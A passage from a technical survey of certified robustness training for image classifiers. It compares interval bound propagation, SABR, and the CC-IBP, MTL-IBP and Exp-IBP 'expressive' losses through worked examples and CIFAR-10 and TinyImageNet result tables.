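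| Mirman and colleagues, any depth | Complete: the correct sign at all radii below the limit | Boxes that come arbitrarily close to touching | No, already for three points |
| Mirman and colleagues, one hidden layer | The correct sign at one fixed radius | Separated boxes | No, with enough alternating points |
| Baader, Müller and colleagues, single-neuron relaxations | Exact: equal to the true range | All boxes | No, already for the maximum of two numbers |

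The tolerance δ explains most of the difference. A classifier's prediction is safe as long as the errors in the bounds are smaller than its margins. On finitely many separated regions, the margins have a positive minimum, and one can choose δ below it. Under completeness, no single δ is small enough for all regions, because the margin shrinks to zero as they approach each other. Exactness rules out any positive δ by definition. Certified training requires neither completeness nor exactness, only correct signs at one radius on as many images as possible. At the usual radii, the negative theorems do not rule this out for networks with two or more hidden layers.

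Certified training also needs a network of practical size, and the theorems do little to establish that one exists. The general constructions grow exponentially with the number of inputs. The bump network is only tens of times larger than CNN7, but it does not generalise. The lower bounds of Li and colleagues either are far below CNN7's size or apply to data unlike natural images. None of these results shows whether a network with tens of millions of weights can have both high standard and high verified accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images.

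The theorems also don't show that training would find such a network. Baader, Mirman and Vechev say they prove only existence, and they leave the required size and the difficulty of the search to later work. They write that if training fails to find an accurate network that IBP can certify, either the network lacked capacity or the optimiser was unsuccessful. A third possibility is that the optimiser successfully minimised the loss, but a different network had a lower loss.

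## The definition of an expressive loss and the four losses that meet it

Networks trained on the adversarial loss take too long to certify, and networks trained on the verified loss misclassify many unmodified images. Researchers have therefore combined the two losses, and De Palma and colleagues proposed that the successful combinations share a property they named expressivity. The term here describes a loss, whereas Baader, Müller and colleagues used it in their work on relaxations to describe the functions a network can compute.

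### The three conditions and the hypothesis

Let L_adv be the adversarial loss of some network on some image, and L_ver its verified loss on the same image. Definition 3.1 of De Palma and colleagues calls a family of losses L_α, with one parameter α between 0 and 1, expressive if

1. L_adv ≤ L_α ≤ L_ver for every α,
2. L_α is continuous in α and increases monotonically with it,
3. L₀ = L_adv and L₁ = L_ver.

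The first condition follows from the other two. "Increases" must include staying constant, since the adversarial and verified losses can be equal. The parameter α is called the over-approximation coefficient.

The worst-case loss also lies between L_adv and L_ver, so by continuity L_α equals it at some α. That α differs between images and changes as the network trains, so at any fixed α between 0 and 1, the expressive loss may be above the worst-case loss on one image and below it on another. A low expressive loss therefore does not prove robustness, which a verifier has to establish after training. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper on training with a teacher network, describes the interpolation as unsound but favourable.

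De Palma and colleagues hypothesise that expressivity is crucial for the best trade-offs between standard and verified robust accuracy, and that the exact formula matters less. When α is close to 0, the loss is far below the worst-case loss, and the resulting network is hard to verify even with branch-and-bound. When α is close to 1, IBP can verify the network, but its standard accuracy is lower. The best value in between depends on the verifier and the difficulty of the problem, and a less precise verifier needs a larger α. An expressive loss covers the whole range with a single parameter, so it can be adjusted to each case.

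The definition restricts only the values of the loss, not how quickly it rises between its two ends or how large its gradients are. For example, replacing α with α² in any expressive loss gives another expressive loss, in which α = 0.1 gives the value that α = 0.01 gave before. The same α can therefore have very different effects in two losses.

### SABR

SABR, short for Small Adversarial Bounding Regions, is older than the definition. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, proposed to run IBP on a small box near an attack point instead of on the whole perturbation region. The loss takes four steps:

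1. Run a PGD attack on the full region to find a point x_adv with a high loss.
2. Choose a fraction λ of the perturbation radius, so that the small box has radius λε.
3. Centre the box on x_adv, but move the centre back towards the image wherever the box would stick out of the region. This means clipping each coordinate to within (1 − λ)ε of its original value.
4. Run IBP on the small box and put the resulting lower bounds on the margins into the cross-entropy.

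Suppose ε is 8/255 and λ is 0.25, so the box extends two pixel levels each way. If the attack raised a pixel by 8 levels, the centre moves back to +6 and the box covers +4 to +8. If the attack raised it by 3 levels, the centre stays at +3 and the box covers +1 to +5.

Müller and colleagues motivate this by splitting IBP's bound on each margin into the centre and radius of the output interval. When the input is the full region, approximation errors make the radius very large, so training mainly shrinks it, which reduces accuracy. They call this over-regularisation. A small box accumulates much less error, and because it contains or nearly surrounds the attack point, they expect the loss on it to be a good proxy for the worst-case loss.

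SABR is expressive with α = λ. At λ = 0 the box is the single point x_adv, where IBP is exact, so the loss is L_adv. At λ = 1 the box is the full region and the loss is L_ver. As λ grows, the lower edge of the box in each coordinate never rises and the upper edge never falls, so each box contains all the smaller ones. IBP's lower bounds on the margins therefore never increase, and the loss never decreases. The loss is continuous in λ because the edges move continuously and IBP applies only continuous operations to them.

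### Three losses from weighted averages

De Palma and colleagues built three more losses to show that a loss can be expressive without being complicated. All three use an attack point x_adv and the IBP lower bounds z̲ᵢ on the full region, but each takes a weighted average at a different stage of the calculation.

CC-IBP, for "convex combinations", averages the margins and then applies the cross-entropy:

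z_α,ᵢ = (1 − α) zᵢ(x_adv) + α z̲ᵢ
L_CC = log(1 + Σ_{i≠y} e^(−z_α,ᵢ))

MTL-IBP averages the two losses:

L_MTL = (1 − α) L_adv + α L_ver

The name stands for "multi-task learning", because one can regard withstanding attacks and being verifiable as two tasks that the network learns together. Exp-IBP averages the logarithms of the losses, which puts the weights in the exponents:

log L_Exp = (1 − α) log L_adv + α log L_ver
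L_Exp = L_adv^(1−α) · L_ver^α

CC-IBP satisfies all three conditions. The third holds because the mixed margins equal the margins at the attack point when α = 0 and the IBP bounds when α = 1. For the second, z̲ᵢ is a lower bound on the margin everywhere in the perturbation region, which contains the attack point, so z̲ᵢ ≤ zᵢ(x_adv) for every wrong class i. The derivative of the mixed margin with respect to α is z̲ᵢ − zᵢ(x_adv), which is therefore zero or negative, so no mixed margin rises with α. Cross-entropy grows when a margin shrinks, so L_CC never falls as α increases. L_CC is also continuous in α, because the mixed margins are linear in α and cross-entropy is a continuous function of them. The first condition holds because L_CC never falls and so stays between its values at α = 0 and α = 1.

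The other two proofs are shorter. L_MTL changes linearly from L_adv to L_ver, and L_ver is at least as large as L_adv. For Exp-IBP, the logarithm of the loss changes linearly, and the exponential function preserves order and continuity. Taking the logarithm requires the losses to be strictly positive, as cross-entropy always is.

All these arguments hold only if the attack point lies inside the region on which IBP computes its bounds. It may lie outside in one important benchmark, CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where De Palma and colleagues ran the training attacks at a radius of 4.2/255 but computed the IBP bounds at 2/255 because this improved the results. An attack point outside the smaller box can have a margin below the IBP bound. If the margin is −1 and the bound is 0.5, the two-class adversarial loss is 1.31 and the verified loss is only 0.47, so raising α lowers the loss. SABR at this radius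 also departs from the definition, because it multiplies the interval bounds by 0.8 before every ReLU. The bounds are then no longer guaranteed, and the loss at λ = 1 is not the verified loss. Some of the best-known results for expressive losses therefore come from losses that only approximately satisfy the definition.

### The order of the losses at equal α

Under cross-entropy, CC-IBP and Exp-IBP never exceed MTL-IBP at the same α, as De Palma and colleagues proved. For CC-IBP, write uᵢ = e^(−zᵢ(x_adv)) and vᵢ = e^(−z̲ᵢ) for the wrong classes, and let u₀ = v₀ = 1 stand for the constant 1 inside the logarithm. With the sums running over 0 and all the wrong classes, the two losses become

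L_CC = log Σ uᵢ^(1−α) vᵢ^α
L_MTL = log [ (Σ uᵢ)^(1−α) (Σ vᵢ)^α ]

By Hölder's inequality, the sum in the first line is at most the product in the second, so L_CC ≤ L_MTL. Equivalently, cross-entropy is a convex function of the margins.

For Exp-IBP, the inequality between weighted geometric and arithmetic means gives

L_adv^(1−α) · L_ver^α ≤ (1 − α) L_adv + α L_ver,

which is L_Exp ≤ L_MTL.

Whether CC-IBP or Exp-IBP is larger depends on the number of classes. With two classes, Exp-IBP never exceeds CC-IBP, because log(log(1 + e^t)) is concave in t, but with three classes it can. Suppose the margins at the attack point are 0 and 10 against the two wrong classes, the IBP bound is 0 for both, and α is 0.5. Then CC-IBP is 0.697, Exp-IBP is 0.873 and MTL-IBP is 0.896. CC-IBP is the lowest because it mixes the margins class by class. The second class's mixed margin is 5, so that class adds almost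 nothing to the loss. A class with a large margin under attack can therefore have little influence on the CC-IBP loss even when its IBP bound is poor.

### A two-class example

Suppose there are two classes, the margin at the attack point is 2, and IBP's lower bound on the margin is −3. The attack fails, but IBP cannot verify the image. The adversarial loss is log(1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.127 and the verified loss is log(1 + e³) ≈ 3.049. At α = 0.1, CC-IBP has a mixed margin of 0.9 · 2 − 0.1 · 3 = 1.5 and a loss of log(1 + e^(−1.5)) ≈ 0.201.

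The gradient with respect to the IBP bound measures how strongly the loss rewards a tighter bound. Let σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), and write z̲ for the bound and z_α for the mixed margin. The size of this gradient is

- α · σ(−z_α) for CC-IBP,
- α · σ(−z̲) for MTL-IBP,
- α · (L_adv/L_ver)^(1−α) · σ(−z̲) for Exp-IBP.

| Loss at α = 0.1 | Value | Gradient on the IBP bound | Gradient on the margin at the attack point | Ratio of the two |
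|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-IBP | 0.201 | 0.018 | 0.164 | 0.11 |
| MTL-IBP | 0.419 | 0.095 | 0.107 | 0.89 |
| Exp-IBP | 0.174 | 0.005 | 0.147 | 0.04 |

The ratio in the last column matters most, since common optimisers such as Adam largely cancel the overall size of the gradients. MTL-IBP gives the IBP bound almost as much weight as the margin at the attack point, even though α is only 0.1, because cross-entropy is steep when a margin is very negative and almost flat when it is clearly positive. CC-IBP applies cross-entropy only once, to the mixed margin, so with two classes its ratio is always α/(1 − α). Exp-IBP multiplies the bound's gradient by an extra factor, here 0.057, which is small whenever the adversarial loss is far below the verified loss.

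MTL-IBP would need α ≈ 0.014, and Exp-IBP α ≈ 0.25, to give the bound the same relative weight as CC-IBP does at α = 0.1. The values that De Palma and colleagues chose for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 increase in the same order, from 0.004 for MTL-IBP to 0.01 for CC-IBP and 0.095 for Exp-IBP.

The differences grow as the network becomes more robust under attack. If the margin at the attack point rises from 2 to 6 and the IBP bound stays at −3, the gradient with respect to the bound falls to 0.0006 for CC-IBP and 0.0002 for Exp-IBP, but remains 0.095 for MTL-IBP. MTL-IBP therefore still trains the network to be verifiable on images it already classifies correctly under attack by a wide margin, while the other two losses have almost no such effect.

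When the IBP bound is close to the margin at the attack point, the three losses hardly differ. With a margin of 1, a bound of 0.5 and α = 0.5, the losses are 0.387 for CC-IBP, 0.394 for MTL-IBP and 0.385 for Exp-IBP. This may be why α = 0.5 worked for all three on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where training makes the IBP bounds much tighter than at 2/255.

### Where SABR and CC-IBP agree and where they part

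SABR shrinks the box on which IBP runs, and CC-IBP runs IBP on the full box and scales down its effect. On the two-neuron network ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) with x between 0 and 1, both give the same result. Let the output be the margin of the correct class, which is 1 for every x, and recall that IBP's lower bound on the full interval is 0. CC-IBP's mixed margin is then

(1 − α) · 1 + α · 0 = 1 − α.

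SABR runs IBP on an interval from s to s + α. The first neuron is at least s + 1 and the second is at most s + α, so the lower bound is (s + 1) − (s + α) = 1 − α, wherever the attack point is.

The two agree because both neurons stay active on the whole interval, so the network is linear at every layer and IBP's error grows in proportion to the interval's size. They can differ when a ReLU switches on or off inside the region. For example, the network 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) computes 1 − |x|. With an image at 0 and a radius of 1/2, the attack finds x = 1/2, where the margin is 1/2, while IBP's lower bound on the full interval is 0. At α = 1/2, CC-IBP therefore has a mixed margin of 1/4. SABR's interval runs from 0 to 1/2, where the second ReLU is always 0, so IBP is exact and the bound is 1/2. For any α up to 1/2, the SABR loss on this network equals the adversarial loss.

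A theorem by Müller and colleagues suggests that this is the typical direction. If the input intervals of a single ReLU layer all have the same radius and their centres are more often negative than positive, the average output radius grows faster than linearly with the input radius. As the input radius grows, a ReLU with a negative centre starts to pass on some width once its interval crosses 0, while one with a positive centre stops passing on the full width. When more centres are negative, the gain outweighs the loss. The assumption of mostly negative centres fits the certified networks they measured, in which between 64% and 74% of the ReLUs were inactive on unmodified images. Across whole networks trained with SABR or IBP, they found that the output radius grew roughly exponentially with the size of the input box. A small box therefore produces far less than a proportional share of the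 error, so SABR usually stays closer to the adversarial loss than CC-IBP does at the same α.

The opposite can happen on the same interval, from −1/2 to 1/2, with a network that computes 1 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) using two separate neurons. Its margin is always 1, so an attack might return x = 1/2. All of IBP's error then comes from the half of the interval that contains this point. At α = 1/2, SABR gives a lower bound of 1/2, while CC-IBP has a mixed margin of 3/4.

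### Earlier losses that do not meet the definition

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, also combined two losses, but one of them was the ordinary loss on the unmodified image, the clean loss:

L = κ · L_clean + (1 − κ) · L_ver

They started training at κ = 1 and gradually lowered it to 1/2 in their main experiments. The loss equals the verified loss at κ = 0, but at κ = 1 it equals the clean loss instead of the adversarial loss, so this family fails the third condition. It can also fail the first condition. If the clean loss is 0.05, the adversarial loss 0.6 and the verified loss 3, a weight of 0.1 on the verified loss gives a combined loss of 0.345, which is less than the adversarial loss.

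Papers differ on which loss κ weights. Gowal et al. and Kaulen et al. use it as the weight of the clean loss. De Palma et al. describe the same method with κ as the weight of the verified loss, where κ rises from 0 to 0.5 or 1. A κ of 0.1 therefore gives the verified loss 90% of the weight in the first notation and 10% in the second.

Returning the unmodified image could be called a very weak attack, since that image is in the perturbation region. With this attack, the adversarial loss equals the clean loss, so the mix that failed the definition is exactly MTL-IBP with α = 1 − κ. Whether a loss counts as expressive therefore depends on which attack defines L_adv, and the definition sets no minimum strength for the attack.

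Other methods miss one end of the range in different ways:

| Method | How the loss varies | Why it is not expressive |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of clean and IBP loss | From the clean loss to the verified loss | Starts from the wrong loss |
| CROWN-IBP | Averages IBP bounds with tighter bounds that also use CROWN, and may add the clean loss | Both sets of bounds are guaranteed, so mixing them never gives the adversarial loss |
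| IBP-R | Adversarial loss plus a multiple of the area of the network's relaxations | Starts correctly but does not end at the verified loss |

CC-IBP has the same form as CROWN-IBP's mixture of bounds, but uses the margins at an attack point instead of the tighter bounds. CROWN-IBP changes its mixture during training, while CC-IBP keeps α constant and tunes it as a hyperparameter.

For these older losses, Kaulen and colleagues tuned the start and end values of κ together with all the other settings. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet, only SABR and MTL-IBP contributed to the joint Pareto front. At 8/255, CROWN-IBP and the mix of clean and IBP loss also contributed, and gave the best verified accuracy among networks with high standard accuracy. Expressivity in the sense of Definition 3.1 is therefore not necessary for a competitive result at the larger radius, although the differences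 between the methods there were small.

### What a loss can and cannot limit

Müller and colleagues blame over-regularisation for the low accuracy of networks trained with IBP. The architecture still determines which functions these networks can represent, and the verified loss only changes how those functions rank.

Suppose an architecture could represent only three networks, each with the same losses on every training image:

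| Network | Adversarial loss | Verified loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 3.00 |
| B | 0.35 | 1.50 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.80 |

MTL-IBP is lowest for A when α is below about 0.14, for B when α is between 0.14 and 0.26, and for C above that. Exp-IBP is lowest for A when α is below about 0.58 and for C above that, so no α makes it lowest for B, the intermediate trade-off. Both losses change continuously with α, but the network that minimizes each one changes in jumps. An expressive loss therefore need not reach every available trade-off between its two ends. Real architectures can represent many more networks, but the definition does not rule out such gaps for them either.

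If we add a network D with an adversarial loss of 0.01 and a verified loss of 0.02, the trade-off disappears. For any formula and any α, an expressive loss is at most 0.02 for D and at least 0.10 for the other three, so D is always the best.

Because L_α ≤ L_ver, a network that brings the verified loss close to zero also brings every expressive loss close to zero, at every α. By the training-set corollary, a large enough network can do this for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, so there need not be any trade-off on the training data, whichever expressive loss is used. This inference combines the definition by De Palma and colleagues with the theorem of Baader, Mirman and Vechev, and appears in neither paper.

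An observed trade-off must then come from the network's limited size, from optimisation or, on test images, from poor generalisation. The loss can still matter in each case. If the network is too small, the loss determines which errors are penalised least, and during optimisation its gradients determine the path the weights take. When many networks fit the training set almost perfectly, the loss can influence which of them training reaches, and they may perform very differently on new images.

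Driving MTL-IBP to zero at a fixed positive α also drives the verified loss to zero, but the same is not true of CC-IBP or Exp-IBP. L_MTL is at least α · L_ver, so the verified loss can be at most L_MTL/α. In the two-class example with an IBP bound of −3 and α = 0.1, raising the margin at the attack point to 20 gives CC-IBP a mixed margin of 17.7 and a loss of about 0.00000002, although IBP still cannot verify the image. A large network could therefore fit the training set almost perfectly under CC-IBP even if its robustness can be proved only with branch-and-bound, or not at all.

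The argument also leaves out regularisation. Most published configurations add a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, so scaling up the logits to reduce the loss increases the penalty. De Palma and colleagues' configuration for CC-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 sets this penalty to zero, and their other regulariser stops acting once the perturbation radius reaches its target, so the objective in the last phase of training is the expressive loss alone.

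Measurements on trained networks show how much the loss affects which network training produces. Müller and colleagues trained CNN7 for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 with IBP, SABR and adversarial training and counted its active ReLUs. On unmodified images, 26.2% were active after IBP training, 35.9% after SABR and 36.5% after adversarial training. Over the whole perturbation region, the interval bounds left 1.2% of the ReLUs undecided for IBP, 3.7% for SABR and 65.5% for adversarial training. The SABR network therefore had about as many active ReLUs as the adversarially trained one, but far fewer undecided ReLUs for a verifier to split.

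They also compared gradient directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point the same way. The similarity to the clean loss gradient was 0.56 for the IBP loss and 0.81 for the SABR loss. This supports their claim that reducing the verified loss on the full region conflicts more with accuracy. But they measured each loss on the network trained with it, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the loss from differences between the two networks.

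De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, kept CNN7 and the CC-IBP loss and added a second term that pulls the network's features, the values just before its last linear layer, towards those of an adversarially trained CNN7 teacher. The largest distance between the two sets of features over the perturbation region is again intractable, so the term interpolates between a lower bound, the distance at an attack point, and an upper bound from IBP. It uses the same α as the main loss, and De Palma proves that it satisfies the same three conditions with respect to these two bounds.

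At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, adding the teacher raised average standard accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and verified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. CNN7 can therefore represent networks that are better on both measures than those produced by training with CC-IBP alone. We can't tell from this experiment whether the better networks had a higher CC-IBP loss or whether training had failed to reach them, because the extra term changes both how the loss ranks networks and the path that training takes. At 8/255, standard accuracy rose by about one point and verified accuracy hardly changed. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at this radius. By the training-set corollary, a large enough network would have no such limitations on the training images.

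## Experiments that vary the over-approximation coefficient

Changing α changes which networks have a low expressive loss, but its effect on accuracy also depends on which of those networks training produces and what a verifier can prove about them. De Palma and colleagues measured this effect by training CNN7 on CIFAR-10 with CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP at a range of α values and evaluating each network on the first 1,000 test images.

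### Accuracy as α rises

Standard accuracy fell steadily as α rose, for every loss and at both radii. The share of images that IBP alone could verify generally rose, except for MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP at 8/255. Adversarial accuracy and verified accuracy under branch-and-bound were less regular, and in some settings they rose and then fell. Müller and colleagues had seen similar behaviour when they varied the box size in SABR.

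Two opposing effects would produce such a rise and fall. At small α, the network is robust on many images for which the verifier does not finish the proof. Raising α tightens the bounds, so more proofs succeed. Once the verifier succeeds on nearly every image where the network is robust, tightening the bounds further adds few proofs, while the network keeps losing accuracy as α increases.

At a radius of 2/255, the best trade-offs between standard accuracy and verified accuracy under branch-and-bound were at α near 0.01 for CC-IBP, between 0.001 and 0.01 for MTL-IBP, and in a narrow range around 0.1 for Exp-IBP. At 8/255, they were near 0.5 for all three. At the smaller radius, standard accuracy fell faster as α increased under MTL-IBP than under CC-IBP, as expected from the larger gradient MTL-IBP puts on the IBP bound. De Palma and colleagues describe Exp-IBP as extremely sensitive to α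 at 2/255. In the earlier example with three networks, a small change in α similarly made the minimiser of Exp-IBP skip the intermediate network, but nobody has shown that this happens in CNN7.

They also computed the losses of these networks on the full test set. The expressive losses stayed close to the adversarial loss, and the best trade-offs occurred where the training loss was lower than the verified losses from IBP and CROWN.

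### Tuned values and the strength of the verifier

The table lists the α values De Palma and colleagues chose for each benchmark. The last two columns show how much of the MTL-IBP networks' verified accuracy depends on branch-and-bound.

| Benchmark | α, CC-IBP | α, MTL-IBP | α, Exp-IBP | MTL-IBP verified by branch-and-bound (%) | MTL-IBP verified by IBP alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | – | 98.38 | 96.67 |
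| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.08 | – | 93.62 | 92.45 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.095 | 63.24 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 35.44 | 34.64 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 26.09 | 0.11 |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 12.13 | 1.41 |

On CIFAR-10, the larger radius needs a larger α because branch-and-bound can do less after training. At 2/255, it completes many proofs even on a network for which IBP proves nothing, so training only has to tighten the bounds slightly. At 8/255, the input intervals are four times as wide, so more ReLUs have an undecided sign and branch-and-bound has far more cases to split. It raises verified accuracy by less than one percentage point over IBP there, so the training loss has to make the interval bounds tight, which requires a large α.

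Published results for older methods fit this explanation. IBP-R, which relies on branch-and-bound after training, reached 62.03% verified accuracy at 2/255, compared with 56.18% for IBP training. At 8/255, IBP did better, reaching 34.97%, compared with 27.55% for IBP-R.

The same α can have very different effects across datasets. MTL-IBP uses α = 0.01 both on TinyImageNet, where IBP verifies almost no images, and on MNIST at radius 0.1, where IBP verifies 96.67% of images. The MNIST networks were also trained at twice the target radius, which makes their bounds tighter at the evaluation radius.

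Limits on computation can also influence the choice of α. Because proofs on ImageNet64 take a lot of computation, De Palma and colleagues ran branch-and-bound only on networks with α of at least 0.05. They chose 0.05, the smallest value they allowed, and suspect that lower values would give better trade-offs. They note that this restriction favours Exp-IBP, whose loss is lower than that of MTL-IBP at the same α.

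The box size in SABR has a similar influence. On TinyImageNet, Müller and colleagues set it to 0.4 of the perturbation radius and obtained 28.85% standard and 20.46% verified accuracy. De Palma and colleagues used a fraction of 0.01 and obtained 38.68% and 25.85%. They also raised the penalty on the weights fifty-fold, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the box size alone, but the gains on both measures show that the original configuration was far from the best available trade-off.

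Tuning α does not make up for a poor lower end of the interpolation. In another experiment at 2/255, De Palma and colleagues replaced the attack point in CC-IBP with the unmodified image and raised α from 0.01 to 0.05 to make verification easier. Standard accuracy was 82.12% and verified accuracy was 38.80%, compared with 80.22% and 62.94% with a single-step attack. At 8/255, omitting the attack reduced verified accuracy by only about two points, from 35.27% to 33.21%, and raised standard accuracy from 53.71% to 57.95%. The choice of attack, which the definition of an expressive loss does not specify, therefore matters most where α is small.

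### The case for a closer approximation of the worst-case loss

It seems natural that a training loss closer to the worst-case loss should produce better networks. Müller and colleagues motivated SABR in this way. Mao, Müller and colleagues, in *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training* (2023), took the idea further with TAPS, short for Training via Adversarial Propagation through Subnetworks. It computes the loss in three steps:

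1. Split the network into a first and a second part, and run IBP through the first part on the full perturbation region. This gives a box of possible intermediate values.
2. For each wrong class, run a PGD attack inside this box to find the intermediate values at which the second part gives the smallest margin.
3. Put these margins into the cross-entropy.

The box contains intermediate values that no permitted image can produce, which tends to make the loss too high. The attacks may miss the worst point in the box, which makes the loss too low, so the two errors partly cancel.

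Training the first part requires the derivative of the attack's result with respect to the edges of the box, which is not well defined. Mao and colleagues therefore define a substitute, called a gradient connector. In each coordinate, the derivative with respect to the lower edge is 1 if the attack point lies on that edge, and falls linearly to 0 as the point moves to the middle of the box. The upper edge works the same way. Both parts of the network can then train together, whereas COLT, an earlier method that also ran attacks on intermediate values, had to train the network in stages. A variant called STAPS replaces the full region in the first part with SABR's small box.

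Evidence that TAPS is more precise comes from a small three-layer network on MNIST, for which a mixed-integer program can compute the exact worst-case loss. The IBP loss was always higher than the exact value. SABR's mean error was about a sixth of IBP's, and TAPS's was about a fifth of SABR's. When small networks were trained with the three methods, their accuracies were lowest with IBP, higher with SABR and highest with TAPS.

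These results show a correlation across three methods that also differ in other ways, and the methods ranked differently with CNN7 on CIFAR-10. At 2/255, TAPS reached 75.09% standard and 61.56% verified accuracy, while the published SABR network was better on both, with 79.24% and 62.84%. STAPS slightly exceeded SABR, with 79.76% and 62.98%. Mao and colleagues attribute the advantage of STAPS to where each method relaxes the bounds. TAPS reduces the effect of IBP only in the later layers, while SABR still regularises those layers strongly because even a small box grows as it passes through the network.

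Their own ablation on MNIST at radius 0.3 gives a stronger reason for doubt. They normally multiply the TAPS loss by the IBP loss, because a network should be both robust and easy to verify. The gradient of this product has one term that reduces the TAPS loss and another that reduces the IBP loss, and a weight w sets the strength of the first relative to the second.

| Training loss | Standard (%) | Adversarial (%) | Verified (%) | Average verification time (s) |
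|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP alone | 97.6 | 93.37 | 93.15 | 2.3 |
| w = 1 | 97.86 | 93.80 | 93.36 | 4.5 |
| w = 5 | 97.94 | 94.01 | 93.62 | 6.9 |
| w = 10 | 98.25 | 94.43 | 93.02 | 15.7 |
| w = 15 | 98.53 | 95.00 | 91.55 | 42.8 |
| w = 20 | 98.75 | 94.33 | 82.67 | 73.7 |
| TAPS alone | 98.5 | 94.50 | 17.50 | 817.1 |

(The last row covers only the test images that the verifier could process in two days.)

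Adversarial accuracy hardly changes from w = 5 to training with TAPS alone, but verified accuracy falls from 93.62% to 17.50%. TAPS was the most precise approximation in the histograms, so precision alone does not produce networks whose robustness a verifier can prove.

This is because the worst-case loss depends only on a network's outputs. The two toy networks both output 1, so even training on the exact worst-case loss would not favor the one that IBP can verify. The IBP loss is therefore useful partly because it is loose, and a more precise approximation removes that looseness.

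Mao and colleagues also varied the point at which TAPS splits CNN7, which works like a coarse adjustment of α. The attacked part ranged from no ReLU layers, which amounts to IBP training, to all six. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, enlarging the attacked part increased standard and adversarial accuracy. Verified accuracy under branch-and-bound also rose until the attacked part was large, though IBP and CROWN-IBP soon failed to verify the networks. At 8/255, all the accuracies first rose, then dropped suddenly and slowly recovered, but verified accuracy never returned to its level with one ReLU layer in the attacked part. Again, training could rely much less on interval bounds at the smaller radius.

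### A test with branch-and-bound

De Palma and colleagues tested the belief more directly on CIFAR-10. They trained CNN7 on 80% of the training images with CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and SABR, using five values of α per radius, ranging from 0.001 to 0.03 at 2/255 and from 0.3 to 0.7 at 8/255. Since the exact worst-case loss is intractable, they ran branch-and-bound for 15 seconds on each logit difference and computed the cross-entropy from the resulting bounds. They did this for 100 of the held-out images and continued after an image was verified, because more time could still tighten the bound.

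They then compared this branch-and-bound loss with the expressive loss used in training. They recorded the average difference, in which positive and negative errors can cancel, and the root mean square difference, which avoids this cancellation. The best network was the one with the lowest sum of standard loss and branch-and-bound loss. The best networks' training losses were above the branch-and-bound loss at 2/255 and below it at 8/255.

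To check the choices of α on more data, they retrained on all the training images, once with the value that gave the best network and once with the value that gave the smallest average difference. The accuracies below are for the CIFAR-10 test set.

| Radius | Loss | Chosen for | α | Standard (%) | Verified (%) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | CC-IBP | Lowest losses | 0.01 | 79.95 | 63.70 | 143.65 |
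| 2/255 | CC-IBP | Closest approximation | 0.003 | 81.93 | 61.12 | 143.05 |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | Lowest losses | 0.007 | 79.26 | 63.33 | 142.59 |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | Closest approximation | 0.003 | 79.86 | 62.43 | 142.29 |
| 2/255 | SABR | Lowest losses | 0.01 | 79.69 | 63.33 | 143.02 |
| 2/255 | SABR | Closest approximation | 0.003 | 81.48 | 60.01 | 141.49 |
| 8/255 | CC-IBP | Lowest losses | 0.5 | 53.62 | 35.11 | 88.73 |
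| 8/255 | CC-IBP | Closest approximation | 0.7 | 51.45 | 35.29 | 86.74 |
| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | Both | 0.3 | 57.15 | 33.84 | 90.99 |
| 8/255 | SABR | Lowest losses | 0.4 | 57.23 | 33.47 | 90.70 |
| 8/255 | SABR | Closest approximation | 0.7 | 51.95 | 35.01 | 86.96 |

De Palma and colleagues conclude that a better approximation of the worst-case loss does not necessarily improve the trade-off. The results support this, but less strongly than the sums make it appear. Where the two criteria chose different networks, one network has higher standard accuracy and the other has higher verified accuracy, so which counts as best depends on giving the two measures equal weight. For MTL-IBP at 8/255, both criteria chose the same α, which was the smallest value tried, so an even smaller one might have given a higher sum.

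Across repeated runs of the main CC-IBP experiment at 8/255, the standard deviation was 0.23 points for standard accuracy and 0.29 for verified accuracy. A difference of 0.3 or 0.6 points in their sum, as for MTL-IBP and CC-IBP at 2/255, could therefore be due to chance. The differences of two to four points at 8/255 are too large for that.

The loss estimates are also rough because they use only 100 images. For comparison, a verified accuracy of about 63% measured on 100 images has a standard error of nearly five percentage points. Using the same images for every α removes some of this noise when comparing values of α, but the α with the smallest average difference could easily change with another sample.

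The branch-and-bound loss is an upper bound on the worst-case loss. At 2/255, the best networks were trained with a loss that was on average above the branch-and-bound loss, and therefore above the worst-case loss, at least on the sampled images. It is less certain that the loss at α = 0.003 was closer to the worst-case loss, because networks trained with a smaller α are harder to verify and their branch-and-bound loss probably exceeds the worst-case loss by more. At 8/255, a training loss below the branch-and-bound loss may still be an accurate approximation of the worst-case loss, which could itself lie well below the branch-and-bound loss.

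The result at 2/255 is also harder to interpret because CC-IBP and MTL-IBP used training attacks at a radius of 4.2/255. Even at α = 0, their losses could exceed the worst-case loss at 2/255. The overestimate therefore comes from both the interval bounds and training against larger perturbations than those used in the evaluation.

SABR used 4.2/255 for its whole loss in this experiment, and the result casts doubt on the usual explanation that SABR works because its small box lies inside the target region and contains the worst input. If an attack changes a pixel by the full 4.2 levels and α is 0.01, the box covers changes from about 4.12 to 4.2 levels in that pixel, so it lies entirely outside the region that the verifier later checks. The network still had higher standard and verified accuracy than the one Müller and colleagues published. De Palma and colleagues infer that SABR owes its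 performance to its expressivity instead. The experiment doesn't establish this, because a method that is not expressive could also benefit from a larger training radius.

### Other settings that interact with α

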